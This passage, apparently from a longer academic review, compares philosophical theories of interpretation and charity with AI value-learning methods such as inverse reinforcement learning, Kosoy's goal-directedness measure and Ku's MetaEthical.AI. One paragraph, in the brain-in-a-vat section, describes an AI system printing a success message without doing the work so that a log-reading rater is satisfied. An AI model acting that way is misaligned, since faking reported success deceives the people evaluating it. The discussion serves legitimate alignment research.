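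The three conditions may conflict. When someone says that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, the most charitable algorithm might represent that person as misunderstanding the question, while the shortest represents them as reasoning badly. Any program that weighs these conditions must set how much charity counts against length, and facts about the person's brain don't determine that weighting. This is Hattiangadi's problem of combining constraints, and the weighting would be a further normative assumption. Elliott also worries that maximising charity will lead us to interpret people as more rational than they are, a problem that Williams's theory faces too.

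Ku's program goes beyond what a person wants now by considering how they might develop. It gives more weight to developments that better meet the person's own standards for making decisions without changing their values in unrelated ways. This would help with the smoker who underestimates the damage to his health. If his standards require following the evidence, the machine should use the true extent of the damage. The answer is less clear if he has no such standards, or conflicting ones.

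One reader expected Ku's proposal to include steps that nobody knows how to compute. Ku replied that only the measure of description length is strictly uncomputable and that an approximation could replace it, although the rest would take an unimaginably long time to run. About 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, and Ku said that code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Her proposal is therefore best seen as a definition of the right answer, which more practical methods might try to approximate.

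A second worry is that a programmed theory of ethics could be brittle, since a small philosophical mistake might ruin everything. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, Ku suggests using the theory of meaning to check whether the programmed theory matches what people mean by "ought". This check would catch some mistakes, but not mistakes in the theory of meaning itself.

Others concern how the program combines different people's values. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, it looked for a compromise between people's rankings of outcomes. A questioner pointed out that a ranking does not show whether someone prefers a middling outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that people would have to rank gambles as well, which is how Ramsey measured desire. The questioner also noticed that the compromise depends on how the machine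 divides the world into outcomes. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and Ben prefers coffee to tea. They disagree about one pair of outcomes, but if the machine counts coffee in a red cup and coffee in a blue cup as different outcomes, they disagree about two pairs. Ku said that the first version took the division as given.

### What a person pursues most effectively

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that does not require looking inside the brain. It starts from the observation that a goal is often much easier to state than to achieve. For example, a courier with thirty addresses may want the shortest possible route. Anyone can add up the length of a route, but finding the shortest one is hard.

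The measure gives each combination of a utility function U and beliefs a score. In words, the score is

cost of the cheapest policy that does at least as well by U as hers − cost of U − cost of her beliefs

Here, cost means the length of a program in bits, plus an allowance for the computing it needs. Beliefs have a higher cost the further they are from a standard prior. A high score means that the person does very well at achieving a simple goal, and that no simple policy could do as well.

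Suppose that the courier always finds the shortest round and has standard beliefs, which cost nothing. Let her policy cost 100 bits, and suppose that no cheaper policy does as well. Visiting the addresses in alphabetical order is the cheapest policy of all and costs 10. With invented costs for the utility functions, the scores are these:

| What the courier wants | Cost of U | Cheapest policy that does as well | Score |
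|---|---|---|---|
| A short round | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| To do exactly what she does | 105 | 100 | −5 |
| A long round | 31 | 10 | −21 |

All three bad readings of her behavior score worse than the good one. If she wants nothing, any policy does as well as hers. If she wants a long round, any policy does at least as well, because hers is the worst possible for that goal. A utility function that rewards her for doing exactly what she does has to contain her whole policy, so it is slightly more complex than the policy it is supposed to explain.

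Armstrong and Mindermann's observer fails where Kosoy's succeeds because it looks for the shortest combination of planner and reward, which favours the greedy reading because its planner is short. Kosoy instead measures how much harder the behaviour is to produce than the goal is to state, and on the greedy reading it is no harder.

A later version appears in *PreDCA*, a summary of a protocol in which a machine would identify its user and act on that user's utility function. Instead of looking for the simplest policy, this version takes the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the courier, she scores 10 bits.

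By contrast, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a utility function by how well we can predict someone's choices if we suppose that she is optimising it. This excludes the reversed reading, which predicts the wrong choices, and gives a low score to the reading on which she wants nothing, which predicts no particular choice. An observer can use the measure to test a proposed goal. But the greedy reading predicts every choice perfectly, so using the measure to search through all possible goals would require a penalty like Kosoy's.

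Kosoy's measure assumes that people pursue what they want with some skill, so it can go wrong when the behaviour is simple. The umbrella woman's rule, to take the umbrella when the trouble is below 3, might take 12 bits to describe. A utility function that explains it, with a number for a soaking and a number for the trouble, might take 15 bits and so score −3. If never taking the umbrella is a policy that takes 4 bits, then the hypothesis that she wants nothing gets a higher score, 3. An observer who watched the rest of her life would have more evidence, but the measure would still give most weight to what she does cleverly. In the same way, a grandmaster who plays chess for the money and cares mainly about her children might look like someone who wants to win at chess.

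One reader of *PreDCA* objected that the protocol would extract a utility function from a flawed human brain as it is, whereas we should want the values the person would have if she were much wiser. Those values would probably take longer to describe, so a measure that penalises length may well fail to select them. Ku's proposal tries to address this by considering how people might develop, but it requires many more assumptions.

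Kosoy had also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has an essentially definite utility function. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research, concedes that the conjecture is false as stated and offers some possible repairs. If the courier never moves abroad, the observer could take a utility function that explains her behaviour and change it so that everything after a move abroad is worth 0. If staying was right under the original function, it will usually be right under the new one, which takes only a few more bits to describe. The observer therefore knows very little about what she would want in another country. A machine much more capable than she is could bring about many situations that her own choices never would, and in those situations it would have the least evidence about what she wants.

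## What philosophical interpreters and value learners share, and where they differ

Every method so far, from Ramsey's bets to Kosoy's measure, has needed assumptions that could not come from its evidence. The methods differ in what they assume and what they use the assumptions for.

| Interpreter | Evidence | What it solves for | What it assumes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and the Stanford experimenters | Choices between bets | Probabilities and utilities | The subject understands the bets, chooses well, and values a prize equally in every state | Whether she thinks a state likely or cares more about what happens in it |
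| Davidson's interpreter | Which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances | Beliefs, desires and meanings | Charity, and preferences that fit Jeffrey's decision theory | Probabilities of things she is unsure of and cares about |
| Lewis's interpreter | Every physical fact about Karl | Beliefs, desires and meanings | Karl is roughly rational and forms beliefs and desires much as we do | How far he departs from us, and how to weigh principles that conflict |
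| Inverse reinforcement learning | Actions in surroundings the observer understands | A reward function | A known planner, usually noisy rationality with true beliefs | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same |
| An observer who prefers simplicity | Everything the subject would do | A planner and a reward function | Short explanations are more probable | The reward function, including whether she wants a thing or its opposite |
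| Systems that infer errors | Actions or ratings, often in several tasks | A reward function together with biases or false beliefs | A limited range of errors, and tastes that stay the same | Errors outside that range |
| Assistance games | Actions, orders and corrections, some of them meant to teach | The human's reward function and a good policy for the robot | She knows what she wants and acts as the robot's model predicts | Whatever the designers left out of the model |
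| Proposals for normative assumptions | Behaviour, often with regret, brain activity or other people's judgements | A reward function or a synthesis of her preferences | These things reveal what she wants | Whether they do, and what she would want in situations she never meets |

### Two ways of dividing up a person

Lewis treats beliefs and desires separately and presumes that people reason roughly well from one to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann separate out only the reward function and put everything else about the person into the planner, without distinguishing false beliefs from bad reasoning.

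Suppose the umbrella woman either thinks rain is 60% likely on a grey morning and chooses perfectly, or knows it is 30% likely but gives rain twice its proper weight when she decides. Either way, she takes the umbrella when the trouble of carrying it is below 0.6 × L, where L is how bad a soaking is for her. This holds for any value of L, so both accounts give her the same planner on grey mornings. She switches when the trouble reaches 3, so L is 5. An observer who wants only her reward function doesn't need to know which account is true. Someone who wants to help her does need to know, because telling her the real odds would change her choices on the first account but not on the second.

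The distinction also matters for charity. Lewis's interpreter can ask whether a woman who has just moved from a wetter town would believe 60%, and the answer may well be yes. But her old town would not explain why she would double the weight of a figure she knows. A designer who assumes that the woman's planner is close to optimal makes assumptions about both her beliefs and her reasoning without examining either.

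The planner does have one advantage over Lewis's theory, which is that it represents biases explicitly. Lewis treats a bias as just a departure from principles that people satisfy only approximately, and the finished interpretation doesn't record it. The program that analyzed Alice's walk to the doughnut shop estimated her impatience as a number, which other researchers can test against what she does next.

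### Charity as a definition and as a guess

Davidson and Lewis also use charity for a different purpose from value learners. For Lewis, and much of the time for Davidson, charity helps determine what a person believes and wants, much as electoral law helps determine who has won by settling which votes are valid. A value learner uses charity to estimate values that don't depend on its estimate, so it can get them wrong, just as a pollster with rules about which answers to count can still misjudge the result of an election.

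Lewis's common-sense principles define what it is to have beliefs and desires. In *Radical Interpretation* he adds the empirical claim that nearly every human being has a system of attitudes that more or less conforms to them. So we might conceivably discover that Karl has no desires, but not that he has desires that thoroughly violate the principles.

On Elliott's account, Lewis took beliefs and desires to be states of the brain, which we label with contents much as we label temperatures with numbers. The principles determine which labels are right, so an interpreter doesn't create Karl's mind. Lewis thought the imaginary interpreter was optional, and Elliott considers it a myth that Lewis was an interpretivist, someone who thinks a person's beliefs depend on an interpreter's verdict.

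In a doctoral thesis, Siantonas (2023) asks whether each well-known version of charity concerns what makes an interpretation correct or how we find the correct one. Davidson was interested in both questions, while Quine was mainly interested in the second, and his version is close to a value learner's. Siantonas compares Quine's point that an apparent contradiction is more likely to be the translator's mistake than the speaker's with Hume's argument that false testimony is always more likely than the miracle it reports. Both arguments are about probability, so the speaker could still have contradicted himself and the miracle could still have happened.

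### McGinn's brain in a vat

McGinn (1986) argues in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that Davidson's principle of charity has an absurd consequence. If interpretation were charitable by its nature, the sceptic's worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world could not arise.

His main example, as Siantonas describes it, is a brain in a vat. The brain says "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode sends a certain voltage into the part that handles vision, and never when there is a round red thing in front of it. An interpreter who matches sentences with the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true will take this one to be about the voltage, and so will count the brain as right. Yet the brain may be in exactly the same state as a twin in an ordinary body who is looking at something round and red.

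McGinn would first use the brain's perceptual system to work out what the brain experiences, and then assume that it trusts its experience. On this interpretation, the brain falsely believes that there is a round red thing in front of it. McGinn admits that someone might systematically distrust their own experience, but claims only that nobody could interpret such a person. Siantonas points out that this makes McGinn's principle about how to find out what people believe. If the principle were part of what belief is, a believer whom nobody could interpret would be impossible.

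Davidson could accept the conclusion that McGinn calls absurd, since he himself used charity to argue against scepticism. But some of Davidson's other conclusions are hard to believe. He doubted that anyone had ever really thought the earth was flat, because a person so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about it at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against people who thought the earth was flat, including Democritus, and that it is surely more charitable to Aristotle to accept that they did think so.

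Lewis's version is less vulnerable, because it attributes to Karl the mistakes we would make with his evidence. If the electrode gives the brain the same evidence the twin gets from his eyes, the brain is wrong, as we would be with that evidence.

A milder version of the brain-in-a-vat case arises in value learning. Suppose a rater can see only a log and says "It works" whenever the log contains a success message, even if the AI system printed the message without doing the work. An interpreter who maximises the truth of what the rater says will take "It works" to mean that the log contains a success message. On that reading the rater is never wrong, and a machine could satisfy her just by printing the message. On McGinn's method, the rater sees the message, trusts it, and believes that the program works, which is false if the work wasn't done. This is clearly the better interpretation, so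 designers of value learners have a practical reason to prefer McGinn's method to truth-maximising charity.

Davidson's later essays give a better argument for building charity in. A child who learns the word "dog" from a few examples has to apply it to new dogs, but those examples also fit many other groupings. The lesson works because teacher and child already find the same things similar. Davidson concluded that people must share ways of generalising before they can share a language.

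Davidson thought that adults, too, understand a speaker by relying on what they have in common with them. When Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy, praises "a nice derangement of epitaphs", the audience understands that she means a nice arrangement of epithets, although no dictionary gives the words those meanings. Davidson saw linguistic conventions as a crutch that we could in theory do without. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell similarly held that ordinary talk rests on a shared sense of what is similar, funny or outrageous. If they are right, charity is more than a good method of interpretation, because words would have no meaning without what it presupposes.

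This is a strong argument that people who talk to each other respond to the world in similar ways. But a whole community can share a misleading response, and people who share a language can disagree about the odds of rain. So the argument supports the claim that meaning requires some charity, but the umbrella woman's 30% is still a guess.

### What a tie means for regret

When two interpretations of a person tie, there may be no fact about which is correct, just as an election has no winner for further polling to find if two candidates get the same number of valid votes. Or one interpretation may be correct without the interpreter knowing it, just as one candidate may be well ahead even though a poll shows them level. Which kind of tie it is affects whether a machine can be wrong about the person.

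Regret makes sense only if there is a reward function to measure it against. In the household robot's case, carrying the umbrella is worth −7 to the woman. If a soaking is worth −10 to her, leaving the umbrella behind brings a regret of 3. If a soaking is worth −5, handing it over brings a regret of 2. Suppose that one of these figures for a soaking is true and that the robot gives each a probability of ½. The robot can then calculate the risk of serving the wrong values with either choice. Leaving the umbrella has an expected regret of 1.5 and handing it over has an expected regret of 1, so the robot should hand it over.

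Now suppose that interpretation fixes what she wants, and that the two interpretations satisfy every principle equally well. Then neither figure is the true one, so the ½ is no longer the probability of anything. Since she has no true reward on this point, regret against it is undefined and the robot can't serve the wrong values.

Some choices are still mistakes. If carrying the umbrella is worth only −4 that day, she is better off with it on both interpretations, so the robot should not leave it behind, even though there is no fact about whether she would be 6 or 1 worse off without it. Asking her would also have a different effect. She can report that a soaking is worth −10 to her if it already is, but if there is no fact yet, she may make up her mind as she answers, perhaps influenced by how the robot put the question, and the robot will then serve a preference it helped to create.

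A robot should be slow to conclude that there is no fact about what someone wants, even if Lewis is right about what desires are. His interpreter declares a tie only after considering every physical fact about Karl, whereas the robot has seen only a few hundred mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the woman would do but nothing about her brain. Their theorem would show that she has no definite desires only if desires were entirely a matter of behaviour, and Lewis didn't think they were.

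Lewis did expect some ties, because no interpretation satisfies all his principles perfectly and several compromises between them may be equally good. One of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Elliott adds that Lewis thought common sense settled little about rare or peculiar cases, because people gain nothing by working out in advance puzzles that will hardly ever come up. That is fine for people, but a machine that acts for millions of them will meet rare cases every day.

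### Which reading the research needs

Most work on value learning assumes that a reward function exists before anyone interprets it. This is clearest in assistance games, where θ is drawn at random before the first move. Skalse and Abate also rely on the assumption when they measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one, as do Lang and colleagues when they compare a policy's apparent value with its true value. The assumption is harmless in a simulation, because the researchers wrote the simulated person's reward function beforehand, but nobody wrote one for the umbrella woman.

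Researchers who only predict behaviour don't need a view of what desires are. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention economists who treat people merely *as if* they had probabilities and utilities, and Ziebart and colleagues could treat Pittsburgh's taxi drivers the same way as long as they only forecast routes. Baker and colleagues studied how people attribute beliefs and desires, so they don't need to say what makes those attributions true. Evans and colleagues also compared their program with people's explanations, but they wanted it to learn real preferences, and human agreement is only a proxy for whether it had learned them correctly.

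Ku's program is a definition of the kind Lewis wanted. Armstrong comes close to this view when he suggests that people's shared assumptions partly define human values. Kosoy's measure could be either a definition or an estimate. Suppose that, for the grandmaster who plays for money, the goal that scores highest is winning at chess. If the measure is a definition, then winning is what the grandmaster wants, but if it is an estimate, the result may be wrong.

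Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition" and measure regret against a given reward function, which suggests that the woman's reward is an independent fact. But they hope to find a decomposition that people would judge reasonable, and that judgment depends partly on who makes it. If reasonable judges determine her true reward, two of them might assign her different true rewards, and a robot could have high regret under one and none under the other. If her reward is independent of the judges, they could all agree and still be wrong. The theorem holds either way, but anyone who builds a machine to keep her regret low has to decide what to measure regret against.

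### Whose standards charity uses

A critic may object that charity only reflects the interpreter's opinions. Lewis replied that an interpreter has no others to use. Davidson similarly argued that an interpreter who wanted to check his norms against other people's would first have to interpret those people, using his own norms.

This is a good answer for a human interpreter, who already has opinions. A machine has none until its designers or training data supply them, so somebody has to choose whose opinions it gets. In *Avoiding toxic charity in argumentation*, Stevens (2025) distinguishes *egocentric* charity, which makes an argument strong from the interpreter's point of view, from *emic* charity, which makes it strong from the arguer's. Stevens holds that only a combination of the two keeps charity from becoming toxic. The same distinction applies to desires, since a machine could interpret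 a woman's choices as sensible by its designers' standards or by hers.

The choice matters more if people have different standards, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that they do. The study that found Americans and Indians explaining the same behaviour differently attributed this to different cultural conceptions of a person, rather than to differences in knowledge or cognitive ability. Giving both groups more information would therefore probably not make their explanations agree.

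People within one culture disagree too, and the Allais paradox shows what can hang on it. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one million. If nothing is worth 0, the first preference implies that

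u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.89 × u(1 million)

and so 0.11 × u(1 million) is more than 0.10 × u(5 million). The second preference implies that it is less. A machine that assumes people maximise expected utility must therefore treat at least one of the two as a mistake. If it picks the first, it will swap a woman's certain million for the gamble. She might say that she would never forgive herself for ending up with nothing when she could have been sure of a million, and plenty of people would call that a reason rather than an error.

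Perhaps a machine should use each person's own view of her mistakes. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, offers some support by deriving a version of charity from the connection between how we interpret people and how they interpret themselves. However, an argument or a change in the order of questions can shift a person's view of her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people partly overlook their own biases. So although her view has the merit of being her own, it is not a fixed standard either.

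The danger grows with how much charity a machine extends to people's values. If it is sure that everyone wants what its designers think good, it has to explain every unusual choice as a false belief or a lapse, and a helpful machine corrects those. Suppose a woman has eaten nothing all day, and her household robot could stir some protein powder into her tea. It thinks there is a 90% chance that she has forgotten to eat, in which case the powder is worth 5 to her. There is a 10% chance that she is fasting for religious reasons, in which case it is worth −100. On average the powder is worth

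0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5

so the robot should leave her tea alone.

If both accounts of her predict the same behaviour, watching her longer will not change the robot's 90%, so a charitable prior can be as hard to overturn as a definition. But a robot that treats charity as a guess still includes the 10% in its calculation, which gives it a reason to ask her before acting. A robot whose designers made it true by definition that people want lunch would add the powder, and would be making no mistake by its own standard.
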